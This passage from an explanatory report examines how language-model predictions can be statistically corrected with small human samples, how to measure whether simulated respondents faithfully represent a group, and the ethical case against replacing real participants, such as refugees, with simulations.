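where *n* is the number of people asked and *N* is the number of profiles. With 10,000 profiles the second part is tiny, so the result depends mostly on how much the model's errors vary from person to person.

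The 200 human answers alone give a standard error of 3.5 points. If the model is wrong about 30% of these people, predicting support for 42 who oppose and opposition for 18 who support, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so using the model makes the estimate less precise. If it is wrong about only 15%, with 27 false predictions of support and 3 of opposition, the standard error falls to about 2.6 points. The model overstates support by 12 points in both cases, but its errors are more consistent in the second.

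Researchers can avoid the loss by giving the predictions less weight:

corrected estimate = mean real answer + *λ* × (mean prediction over the large set − mean prediction over the people asked)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the first formula, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the model's predictions. With a large file of profiles, the best *λ* is close to the covariance of the answers and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. Predictions that are only weakly related to people's answers therefore get little weight. When 30% of the predictions are wrong, the best *λ* in this example is about 0.42, and the estimate becomes 48 + 0.42 × 2 = 48.8%.

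The table also gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people researchers would have to survey to get an equally precise estimate without predictions.

| Predictions that are wrong | Weight (*λ*) | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None used | 0 | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 30% | 1 | 3.8 points | 172 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 3.2 points | 241 |
| 15% | 1 | 2.6 points | 356 |
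| 15% | 0.72 | 2.5 points | 411 |

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) approximates the effective sample size as *n* / (1 − *R*²) when the predictions are well scaled and the file is very large. Here *n* is the number of people surveyed, and *R*² is the share of the variation in their answers that the predictions account for. An *R*² of 0.1 is equivalent to surveying 11% more people, and an *R*² of 0.4 is equivalent to surveying 67% more.

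Weighting also adds error, because researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same few human answers. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when this error outweighs the benefit. If answers and predictions follow a bell curve, adding the predictions improves on using the human answers alone only when the correlation between the two is greater than 1/√(*n* − 2), which is about 0.24 for 20 people and 0.07 for 200. Using the same answers to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this but raises the required correlation for 20 people to about 0.35.

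### Results on real surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three questions from two American surveys. A nutrition survey of about 8,500 people asked what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers converted the answers into calories. The other two questions, from Pew's survey panel, asked people how their standard of living compared with their parents' at the same age and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

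The researchers produced synthetic answers in four ways and corrected each set with 100 real answers, choosing the weight automatically. The table shows the average error across the three questions, as a percentage of the true value, and the range of gains in effective sample size.

| How the model produced answers | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
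|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1.0–2.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the SubPOP survey data | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3–1.9% |
| Prompted with demographics | 56% | 4.3% | 2.6–6.1% |
| Prompted with a persona based on past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 1.0–14.2% |

The error fell sharply, but mostly because of the 100 real answers. The average weight on the predictions was about 0.15 for the nutrition question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. Adding the predictions was like asking 1 to 14 more people. At full weight, the predictions reduced the effective sample size by an average of 32% to 43%, depending on how the model produced them. Three of the four models were small open ones and the fourth was GPT-4o mini, so all were weak by current standards.

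Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 real answers between training the model and correcting its predictions. Researchers can't use the same answers for both, because a model may look more accurate on answers it has already seen, which would make the correction too small. On the nutrition question, using 20% of the answers for training and 80% for correction gave the lowest error. Using 60% or more for training raised the average error from about 1.2% to 3.0%, while the gain in effective sample size rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%. For an accurate estimate, it is better to use most of the human answers for correction, though the best split may differ for other surveys.

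A larger test suggests that a language model often isn't the best source of predictions. Wei and Zhu used 83 questions from two American surveys, with census records for more than three million people as the large file. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys increased the effective sample size by an average of 12.2% for health questions and 7.5% for opinion questions. The best language models added less than 3% for either kind. Unlike these statistical models, language models can predict answers to a question that nobody has asked before. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as good as those of a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 real answers.

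Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested newer models with a simpler method. They asked each model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer, then averaged that estimate with people's actual answers, counting it as a certain number of extra people. On 961 older survey questions, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a survey of 23 randomly chosen people. In the earlier example, counting a 62% prediction as 23 extra people would move the result of the 200-person survey from 48% to 49.4%.

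Using several models hardly helped, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All 16 models together were about as useful as 25 human respondents. Showing a model real results from the same survey helped much more. In a set of weekly American polls, giving Claude Fable 5.2 the results from half the questions made it as useful as about 50 respondents on the other half, up from 31.

This kind of averaging is riskier than rectification because it sets the model's weight from past questions instead of measuring its error on the question at hand. That error varies widely, with the worst tenth of the questions accounting for half of the best model's total squared error. On the African and Latin American surveys and one set of global questions, even the best model's predictions were worth only as much as 13 to 17 respondents, so the model would add least where aid agencies most need help.

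### Deciding where to ask people

An organisation with a fixed budget can gain more by asking more people the questions its model predicts poorly. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that the best weight on a language model's predictions was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another. When every question went to the same number of people, weighted correction reduced the average squared error by only 3.6% in the first dataset and 1.5% in the second.

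Ye and Yoganarasimhan then varied how many people answered each question. If interviews cost the same and all questions matter equally, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after using the predictions. A question with four times as much remaining variance should go to twice as many people. Nobody knows this variance before a survey begins, so they trained another model to predict it from past surveys. The reductions in squared error grew to 11.4% and 10.5%, enough to save about one interview in ten at the same accuracy. An agency working with newly displaced people may have no past surveys to train such a model on.

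### Filling gaps in humanitarian surveys

Aid agencies often have some real survey answers from a country but too few from each region. *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys* (Sibilla, Voukelatou and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to fill these gaps. The team, which included researchers from the UN World Food Programme, generated household records, such as income and food consumption, with a normalizing flow instead of a language model. A normalizing flow learns to turn random numbers into realistic data.

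The researchers took eight surveys from Ethiopia, Sri Lanka, Mozambique, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Yemen and hid most of the data. In the hardest test, they usually kept one cluster of about ten households per region. They trained the model on these households and on local information such as wealth, environmental conditions and travel time to a market. They then compared the households it generated with the hidden ones.

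On nearly every measure, the generated households matched the spread of real answers within regions better than repeated copies of the sampled households did. A simpler statistical model given the same local information estimated regional averages about as well, but the normalizing flow gave better counts of households at risk in six of the eight surveys. These counts matter to an agency planning food aid because a region's average can look acceptable while many families go hungry.

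The results were less useful for deciding which region to help first. The model ranked regions more accurately than copying the sampled households did in three surveys, about equally well in four, and less accurately in one. The gains also shrank as the real sample grew.

Unlike rectification, the method uses the real answers to train the model, which leaves no separate sample for measuring the model's errors. It also assumes that local conditions relate to people's needs in the same way throughout a country, which could be badly wrong where fighting has cut off one region. The study didn't test this, since every region contributed some households to the training data. Leaving out rural households increased errors in the socioeconomic measures.

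### Groups, missing people and reasons

A correction that works for a whole population can fail for the groups within it. Suppose 40% of women and 56% of men support a policy, and a model predicts 60% for both. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall correction is −12 points, which gives 48% for each group and hides the 16-point gap between them. Mozer proves that asking more people doesn't remove this kind of error. Researchers need a separate correction for each group, which here would be −20 points for women and −4 for men.

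Krsteski and colleagues saw a similar problem in the nutrition survey. After they applied one overall correction, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Correcting each group's predictions separately requires enough people from each group. A random sample of 200 would include only about 10 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and the standard error of their average could be as high as 16 points. For large groups, Bang and colleagues found a possible alternative, which is to give the model the poll's overall result. With that result, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for groups within the population were as accurate as asking 163 members of each group, compared with 27 without it. But the 163 is an average over 20 demographic and political groups in one American poll, and Bang and colleagues still recommend full human samples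 for populations that are underrepresented online.

The people surveyed must also represent the community. If an agency surveys only the registered residents of a refugee camp, the corrected results will leave out the views of new arrivals, just as digital twins of registered residents would. Surveying more registered residents would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. Wei and Zhu likewise warn that the method doesn't fix errors caused by people who refuse to answer or whom the survey can't reach.

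Even a perfect correction of the estimate leaves each synthetic answer unchanged. *Valid Survey Response Simulations* (Gligorić) gives the example of women aged 66 to 70 with similar weights, the same ethnicity and no special diet. They ate from about 500 to 2,500 calories a day, and a model given only their profiles can't tell them apart. Researchers can correct the average number of calories, but this doesn't change the meals the model invented for each woman.

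A small human sample can only partly correct the reasons that synthetic respondents give for their opinions. Researchers could count how many synthetic and real people mention cost, for example, and correct that percentage. But they can't apply a numerical correction to a paragraph about why someone stopped going to a clinic, and if they counted only the reasons they expected, they would miss any that only the patients knew about.

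## How to measure faithfulness to a group

Each claim about a group needs its own comparison with real people, because a model corrected to give the right percentage of members who support a policy may still misreport their reasons. Researchers can test whether a model gets the group's average answer right, as well as the spread of answers, the differences between subgroups, and the reasons and words members use. They can also ask members whether they recognise themselves in the output.

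A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four language models the profiles of people who had answered a 2024 EU survey about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched individual answers most closely, but other models sometimes matched the overall spread of answers better. Several models ranked age and education groups in roughly the right order, even where the scores were inaccurate. The researchers chose not to combine these results into one score, because any weights would be arbitrary and a total could hide a failure.

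### The right average and the right spread

Suppose members of a community rate their clinic from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and two models predict the ratings.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Model A matches the average and the most common answer (both 3) but leaves out the 30% of members who gave the clinic the lowest or highest rating.

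Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for two sets of percentages to match:

total variation = ½ Σᵢ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

*pᵢ* is the share of members who chose option *i*, and *qᵢ* is the model's share for the same option. The distance is 0 when the percentages are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For Model A, the differences are 15, 10, 50, 10 and 15 points, which add up to 100, and half of that is 50 points, or 0.5. The formula halves the sum because every misplaced answer is counted twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

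Total variation treats a shift from 1 to 2 the same as a shift from 1 to 5. That is fine for options with no order, such as food, shelter and work, but ratings have an order. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers have to move. For ratings one point apart, it is

Wasserstein distance = Σᵢ |*Pᵢ* − *Qᵢ*|

where *Pᵢ* is the share of members who gave a rating of *i* or lower, and *Qᵢ* is the model's share. For the members, these running totals are 15, 35, 65, 85 and 100%. For Model A, they are 0, 10, 90, 100 and 100%. The differences are 15, 25, 25, 15 and 0 points, so the distance is 0.8, meaning that answers would have to move by an average of 0.8 points. Dividing by the length of the scale, which is 4 points here, gives 0.2 and allows comparisons between questions with different scales.

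Model B also has a total variation of 0.5, but its Wasserstein distance is 1.5 because it moves most members to the bottom of the scale. An agency that looked only at total variation would think the two models were equally good.

Unlike either distance, the variance shows that Model A's main fault is making people seem too alike. The variance is 0.15 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.6 for the members and 0.2 for Model A.

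Current models make errors like Model A's. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven tests on nine recent models, using 20 sources of human data. On an eleven-point question about immigration from a European survey, people used every point, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. All nine models left out some answers that people gave in that survey.

### How closely people match one another

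Even two random samples of real people from the same group will differ by chance. In the clinic example, two samples of 100 members would have a total variation of about 0.11 on average, so a model that came within 0.11 of one sample would match it as well as a second sample of people would. This is one kind of human ceiling. The other kind compares people with their own later answers, and researchers use it to calculate the normalised accuracy of digital twins.

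A model can score too far above a human ceiling. In one personality dataset, Chidichimo and colleagues found that people gave the same answer to a repeated question about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen3.8-27B and 99% for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma is too consistent if the aim is to imitate people. Across differently worded versions of the same question, people's answers matched about 85% of the time, and eight of the nine models' answers matched every time.

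A model can also give the same answers each time it is asked and still contradict itself. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time, but it endorsed opposite statements about the same personality 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people.

Researchers also need a lower reference point, such as the score of a simple statistical program. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered questionnaires about their work. It scored each model on six kinds of statistical similarity to the human data.

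| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The real answers of 100 employees | 0.89 |
| A statistical program that used other employees' answers | 0.82 |
| The best language model, given the profiles of the same 100 employees | 0.81 |

The program had an advantage because it learned from real answers to the same questionnaires. But anyone with such answers could do about as well without a language model.

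### Stable answers can still be wrong

Researchers often run a simulation twice and take similar results as a good sign. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues tested whether this is justified. According to *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the economics blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), they surveyed three groups of people about plant-based meat and used ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini to generate 21 synthetic datasets. They repeated the survey in three weekly waves and compared 123 variables.

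| How the researchers obtained the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch of people | 0.59 |
| Building respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| Creating varied personas first, then expanding them | 0.86 |
| Surveying real people | 0.87 |

The best method was almost as consistent as surveying people, but average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. Agreement also improved much less than consistency did, so a method can become more consistent and still misreport what the group thinks.

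The human answers came from Prolific, an online panel, so they may differ from those of the general public. That limits what the study shows about consumers, but the synthetic samples were still inaccurate, because they were supposed to resemble people like the Prolific respondents.

### Subgroups and connections between answers

An overall distance can hide a large error for a small group. Suppose 90% of a community speaks the majority language and 10% speaks a minority language. If a model's total variation is 0.05 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority, then for the whole community it is at most

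0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105

This score is about what a second sample of 100 people would get, so the model would look excellent even though it got most of the minority's answers wrong. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers must report accuracy for subgroups, since important decisions often affect those subgroups most.

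Many datasets have too few people to measure accuracy for subgroups. With 30 members of a subgroup, even a model that gave the subgroup's true percentages would have an average total variation of about 0.14 in the clinic example. Chidichimo and colleagues set 30 people as their minimum. In one of their datasets, only one of 400 combinations of question and subgroup met the requirements, and in another none did. A report based on those datasets should describe subgroup accuracy as unknown, even if the overall results are good.

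Improvements also need checking group by group. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used real percentages to adjust the ones models predicted, which improved the match by 16.3% on average. The adjustment needed as few as five examples, but it worked less well for some demographic groups than for others.

A model can get the percentages right for every question and group but still combine answers in the wrong way. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted each model's answers until the totals for every question matched the human ones, then compared each person's full set of answers. On their measure, another human sample would score about 1, and higher scores are worse. The six models scored between 1.13 and 1.23. A statistical program that also used the links between pairs of questions scored 1.04 on one survey and 1.09 on the other.

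Errors like these can lead to false conclusions about causes. A researcher might ask whether a good attitude to change makes employees more engaged and so improves their work. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested seven such chains that had no significant effect in the human data, and four of them had a significant effect in the synthetic data. Predictive models trained on the synthetic answers also did worse at predicting real people than guessing the average for everyone (an average *R*² of −0.14), while those trained on human answers had an *R*² of 0.28.

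An agency that wants to know what would change members' minds needs to run an experiment with members. Chidichimo and colleagues used 24 comparisons in which people rated a policy argument from 0 to 10 and only the person delivering it varied. Changing that person moved ratings by an average of 0.52 points. Grok 4.3's predictions of these effects were off by an average of 0.23 points, and Claude Opus 5's by 1.10, about twice the average effect.

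All of these tests use what people say, and people don't always do what they say they will. Kutzner and colleagues want researchers to test simulations against behaviour whenever a decision depends on what people will do. For example, an agency planning transport for refugees returning home could predict perfectly how many will *say* they plan to return and still order far too many or too few buses.

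### Individual predictions and stated uncertainty

The most accurate predictions of individuals' answers don't together give a realistic picture of the group. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained conventional statistical models on the real survey answers. These models predicted individuals' answers better than the language models did, but their predictions varied much less than the real answers.

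Good guesses about individuals vary less than the individuals' real answers. If people's profiles account for 20% of the variation in the clinic ratings, the guess with the smallest typical error is the average rating among people with the same profile. These guesses would have a variance of 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, compared with 1.6 for the real ratings. Such a guess might be useful for filling in one missing answer, but a set of them is unsuitable for describing the community's disagreements.

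A model can serve both purposes if it gives a probability for every possible answer. Researchers then check its calibration, meaning whether answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated overall and still fail for particular groups, for example if its 70% answers are right 90% of the time for men and 50% for women.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 70% of refugees plan to stay where they are, a model that gives every refugee a 70% chance of staying is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one refugee from another. The log score tests both properties. For each person, the model receives a penalty of

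−ln *q*

where *q* is the probability it gave to that person's real answer. Giving everyone a 70% chance leads to an average penalty of 0.61. Giving everyone a 99% chance of staying raises the penalty to 1.39, because the model was almost certain about the 30% who plan to leave. A model that gave a 90% probability to whatever each person really answered would have a penalty of only 0.11.

### Answers the model may already have read

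A model trained on a survey's published results may reproduce them correctly but fail on a new question. Researchers call this data leakage.

One way to check whether a model has memorized a survey is to see whether it can recite the questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that models recalled at most 4.7% of the questions word for word, and that recall was unrelated to their scores. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could have learned the survey's results from an article that never quoted the questions. Testing models on unpublished answers, or on answers people gave after training ended, is safer.

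SimulacraBench, a competition at the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, takes the second approach. It uses unpublished surveys from three UN-system organisations.

| Survey | People | Countries | Questions to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian refugees (UNHCR) | 10,300 | 4 | 213 |
| Religion and vaccination (UNICEF) | 19,800 | 10 | 12 |
| Job seekers' skills (World Bank) | 6,900 | 3 | 76 |

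MacLennan and colleagues had announced four surveys covering 15 countries, but the total is 14 according to the competition's website. Some countries appear in more than one survey.

Teams never see the real answers. They receive the questions and practice data with invented answers, then submit a program. The organisers run it without an internet connection, let it see a few of each person's answers, and have it predict the rest. Each team gets back a single score based on the log score. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is what a program would get by giving everyone the overall percentages for each question. A formula with these properties is

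score = 1 − (model's average penalty / average penalty when using the overall percentages)

In the refugee example, the model that gave 90% to each person's real answer would score 0.83, and the one that gave everyone a 99% chance of staying would score −1.27. A team therefore can't win by knowing only what most refugees think or by sounding certain.

The competition is a limited test of faithfulness because one overall score won't show a team whether its model misjudged refugees in one country or women in all of them, and the surveys leave out people they failed to reach. Development submissions closed on 13 November 2026, and no results were public by early December. According to NeurIPS (2026), organisers will have the opportunity to publish analyses afterwards. A breakdown by group would be more useful to aid agencies than knowing which team won.

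### Reasons and words

Researchers can compare how often people and models give each reason. Suppose 40% of patients who missed appointments mention the bus fare and 25% mention rude staff, while the model's figures are 70% and 5%. The model would lead a clinic to offer travel vouchers and do nothing about the rude staff. The readers who count the reasons should not know who wrote each text, and they should take their list of reasons from the patients' own texts.

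To measure whether a model sounds like a group's members, researchers also need texts by outsiders, such as the imitations that Wang and colleagues collected. Suppose the model's texts have an average similarity of 0.60 to members' texts, and two halves of the members' texts have a similarity of 0.75 to each other. The model's texts clearly differ from the members' texts, but perhaps only because their style is more polished. If the model's texts have a similarity of 0.68 to the outsiders' imitations, style is a less likely explanation, since people wrote those texts too. The model probably portrays the group more as outsiders do than as members do.

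Some measures don't require human texts. Lutz and colleagues counted "marked words", which appear unusually often in texts about one group compared with others, and measured how much each group's texts varied in meaning. Non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas used more marked words than other personas. These measures are an easy way to find possible stereotypes, but they compare simulated groups only with one another, so they can't show how real members write.

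### Do members recognise themselves?

Members can notice errors that a list of reasons or a measure of similarity would miss. Outsiders are a poor substitute. *ModelCitizens* (2025) asked people to rate how harmful posts were to eight identity groups, and found that members rated them differently from non-members.

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compared how people in Bangladesh and seven models answered 100 questions a sociologist wrote about politics, religion and gender. People answered as themselves, and the models answered as a man, a woman, a supporter of one of the two main parties, or a Muslim, Hindu, Christian or Buddhist. Three Bangladeshi experts judged about 87% of the human answers to be good, compared with 61.7% for the best model, GPT-5, and 37.3% for the worst.

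Participants also rated the personas from 1 to 7 for credibility, consistency, completeness, clarity, empathy and likability, using the Persona Perception Scale. People's answers scored highest on all six. They averaged 6.21 for credibility, compared with 5.48 for GPT-5 and 4.90 for Grok 3. The models also used more cheerful language than people did, with more words like "harmony" and "freedom" and fewer like "violence" and "corruption".

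For example, when asked who declared Bangladesh's independence, a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party called the rival party's account "a deliberate distortion of history". GPT-5, playing a supporter of the same party, wrote that the title "Father of the Nation" should not be monopolised and that millions had taken part in the struggle. Few readers would guess from GPT-5's answer how bitter the dispute is.

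The scores are less clear than the example. The experts also marked down the answer GPT-5 gave as a supporter of the Awami League, the rival party, though it made nearly the same points as the human answer. They may have reacted to its style or guessed that a model wrote it. The perception scale also measures whether a persona seems real and likeable, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Female personas generally received the highest perception ratings, even though most models gave fewer good answers as a woman than as a man.

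### When people approve of their own agents

Members' approval is harder to interpret when they helped make what they are judging. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build AI agents that would express their views on home energy. Each person completed a survey, then corrected the agent's description of them in an interview. Participants then compared the agent's answers to a few questions with their own. When the answers clearly differed, the researcher updated the description and tried again. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

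The people and their agents then answered new questions separately, and their agreement ranged from almost complete to almost none. The agents never chose the neutral option, gave strong answers more often than the people did, and differed much less from one another. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging during shortages of renewable power, the agent was in favour and the person was against. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

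Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons for it:

- Participants mostly saw tests that ended well, because the researcher fixed the failures.
- People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as being specifically about them.
- They may have wanted something they helped to build to succeed.
- Some agents gave more socially acceptable answers than their owners had.

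In one case, a participant wanted a discount tariff to discourage people from sitting at home watching television. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change when they used power. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The two ended up agreeing, but the participant may have changed their view more than the agent did.

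Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and Fell makes no such claim. People's views on unfamiliar topics also shift, so the later answers aren't definitive either. But the pattern is a reason for caution in any project that treats approval as proof of faithfulness, including one where members edit a joint statement and then approve it.

In a stricter test, members would answer new questions before seeing any output. They would then rate unlabelled answers from their own agent, another member's agent and real people. If they rated the other member's agent as highly as their own, their approval would be weak evidence that their agent represented them in particular.

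### Why another model is a weak judge

Asking a group's members to judge outputs takes time, so many researchers have a second language model decide whether an output sounds like the group. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that studies of model judges mostly establish face validity, meaning that the judgements look reasonable. But models' wrong judgements often look reasonable too.

The judge may also share the first model's mistakes. If both models' training text about blind people came mainly from sighted writers, the judge may not detect that an answer reflects an outsider's view. Giving the judge a persona may not help, because it can bring out the same kind of stereotypes, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) notes.

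*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) shows which judgements are harder for a model. A model and three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for years compared pairs of answers. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The model agreed with the people fairly well on which answer better matched a value that someone had stated in a survey (0.63), but much less on which answer had a more authentic tone and reasoning (0.32).

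Models also have more trouble detecting subtle differences. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) tested models on telling faithful imitations of a personality from unfaithful ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A Qwen model's score fell from 0.86 on obvious differences to 0.72 on subtle ones, and a Llama model's fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Judging one aspect at a time, such as the position an answer takes, raised the scores on subtle differences to 0.79 and 0.73.

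Model judges are more useful for narrow questions that can be checked against a text. Chidichimo and colleagues used one to check whether 512 written profiles followed from people's own answers, and kept the 430 that passed. Checking a profile for a job the person never had, for example, doesn't require knowing what it is like to belong to their group.

### Which tests each claim needs

Chidichimo and colleagues do not set one pass mark for every use, because an error that is harmless in a pilot study could result in food going to the wrong camp. Before seeing the results, whoever plans to use the output should decide how large an error they can accept. Every test in the table needs human answers that the model has not seen.

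| Claim based on a model's output | Tests it requires |
|---|---|
| "62% of members support this." | Compare the figure with answers from a random sample of members. |
| "Members disagree about this." | Measure total variation or Wasserstein distance and compare the variance, using a second human sample as the ceiling. |
| "Women want this more than men do." | Measure the error for each group and for the gap between them, with enough people in both. |
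| "This person would probably say yes." | Compare predictions with the person's own answers, and check calibration and the log score. |
| "Members who distrust the clinic avoid vaccines." | Compare the link between the two answers with the link in human data and in a simple statistical program. |
| "This message would change their minds." | Run the same experiment with members and compare the size of the effect. |
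| "A third of the refugees will return." | Compare predictions with what people later did. |
| "These are members' reasons, in their own terms." | Compare the text with writing by members and with outsiders' imitations, and have readers count the reasons without knowing the source. |
| "Members feel that this represents them." | Ask members to rate unlabelled answers to new questions, after they have given their own. |

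## Consent, authority and the case against substitution

Suppose a model passed all those tests for the residents of a refugee camp. An aid agency there wants to replace food parcels with cash, and the model correctly predicts that 70% of residents would approve. The accuracy of that prediction doesn't settle whether the agency still has to ask them.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that good predictions would not be enough to justify replacing human participants with AI. They reviewed 16 proposals for doing so (13 papers and technical reports and three commercial products). Fourteen promised greater speed or scale, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data and six less risk of harm to participants. Only one was critical of the idea overall.

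Agnew and colleagues object partly to faults in the models of the time, which made false statements, handled minority opinions poorly and had no information about changes in attitudes after their training. They accept that better models could remove these faults, but think that replacing participants with models would still deprive participants of representation, meaning that someone finds out what they need and responds to it, and of inclusion, meaning a share of the power to decide. Researchers would also lose the understanding that comes from being able to imagine themselves in a participant's place.

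To illustrate the loss of understanding, Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, which records a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher can't count this as a preference because she has no reason to think the alien has preferences like hers. This matters if she wants to know why people answer as they do. It matters less to an agency that only wants a percentage and has already checked the model against people, because the model can be a useful measuring tool without having preferences like theirs. The other two losses are harder to answer.

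### A prediction can't bargain

People who take part in research can withhold information, drop out, complain or resist. If something unethical happens, they can tell a regulator or a newspaper. Agnew and colleagues point out that a simulated participant does none of this on anyone's behalf.

In the cash example, residents might agree only if the agency pays women directly, or might change their minds when the camp's one shopkeeper raises prices. A very good model could predict these responses too, but the agency would then be on both sides of the negotiation, choosing which predicted demands to accept. It would have made no promise to residents that they could later accuse it of breaking.

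Some people who build and test simulations share this concern. Hu and colleagues warn in SimBench's ethics statement that, even as models improve, replacing participants with simulations could harm marginalised communities by removing their chance to shape decisions directly.

An accurate simulation can make things worse for the community it represents. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes a simulation of a country's immigrants. One government could use it to design better housing and health services, while another could use it to work out how immigrants respond to enforcement and plan more effective deportations. Greater accuracy would help both governments. Immigrants could at least refuse to help if they were asked in person instead of simulated.

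### What interviewers missed in simulated people

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers in the United States to interview simulated participants. Each researcher brought a transcript from a recent study, gave GPT-4 a description of a person similar to the interviewee, and adapted the original questions for the model. At first, many were surprised by how much the model's answers matched what their participants had said. For example, simulated complaints about having no control over daily routines in care homes closely resembled what older adults had told one researcher.

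Differences between the model and human interviewees appeared as the interviews went on. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers little information about their own work, until some drivers told her they had all they needed about their work history. The model's answers rarely challenged a question like this. When it played an employee under algorithmic management, its answers included benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. Another researcher recalled an occupational therapist who first gave the "best practice" answer, that staff try not to separate people with dementia from other residents. On the fourth day, the therapist admitted that staff often do.

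People also chose what not to say. One gig worker was reluctant to discuss a topic, and the researcher could tell that he knew more. Kapania and colleagues note that a model may answer where a person would have kept something private.

The study is limited because it used one model from 2024 with short persona prompts, and the researchers knew they were talking to software. Interviewing is also their job, so they had reason to dislike a replacement for it. A current model with a longer prompt might argue more and flatter less, but its invented refusals and complaints still wouldn't protect anyone's privacy or give anyone a hearing. One researcher, discussing trans people's experiences, said, "I wanna talk, I wanna be heard."

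One defence of substitution is that it spares people distressing questions. Agnew and colleagues concede that the technical faults of models don't weaken this argument. One proposal they reviewed was to use simulated people to test what to say to someone who is suicidal, which is better than experimenting on a person in crisis. One of Kapania's interviewees also saw a use in simulating members of hate groups, whom researchers may not feel safe meeting.

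The defence is weaker when an agency decides on refugees' behalf that they shouldn't have to talk about violence. Some would prefer not to, but others may badly want someone to record what happened. If the agency asks, each refugee can decline the interview or skip a question. Another of Kapania's interviewees suggested that researchers should work with community members and learn how to discuss sensitive topics.

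### When a prediction is cheaper than a question

One proposal that Agnew and colleagues reviewed estimated that using a language model cost about a thirtieth as much as paying people on a popular online platform. As predictions get cheaper and better, a survey adds less information for its price. A manager who counts only information will therefore commission fewer surveys, even if nobody decides that residents' participation is unimportant. That manager leaves out the survey's other benefits, such as the chance for residents to raise a problem the agency hadn't thought of.

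A simulation should be compared with what the agency would otherwise have done. Defenders can argue that some data is better than none, which is most convincing when fighting has closed a region and a decision can't wait. If the agency's existing documents would lead it to the right choice 60% of the time, and adding a simulation raises this to 65%, the simulation helps. But if it also reassures the agency enough to cancel a visit that would have raised the figure to 80%, using it makes the right choice less likely.

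If no one can reach a group, no one can check a model's predictions about it. Luo and colleagues would therefore exclude a marginalised group from a simulation that plays a significant role in policy if nobody can validate the simulation with that group, and would state the exclusion prominently in the official record. This seems too strict for an emergency lasting a few days, when a rough estimate labelled as a guess could still help, but about right for a programme lasting a year, when there is time to find someone to ask.

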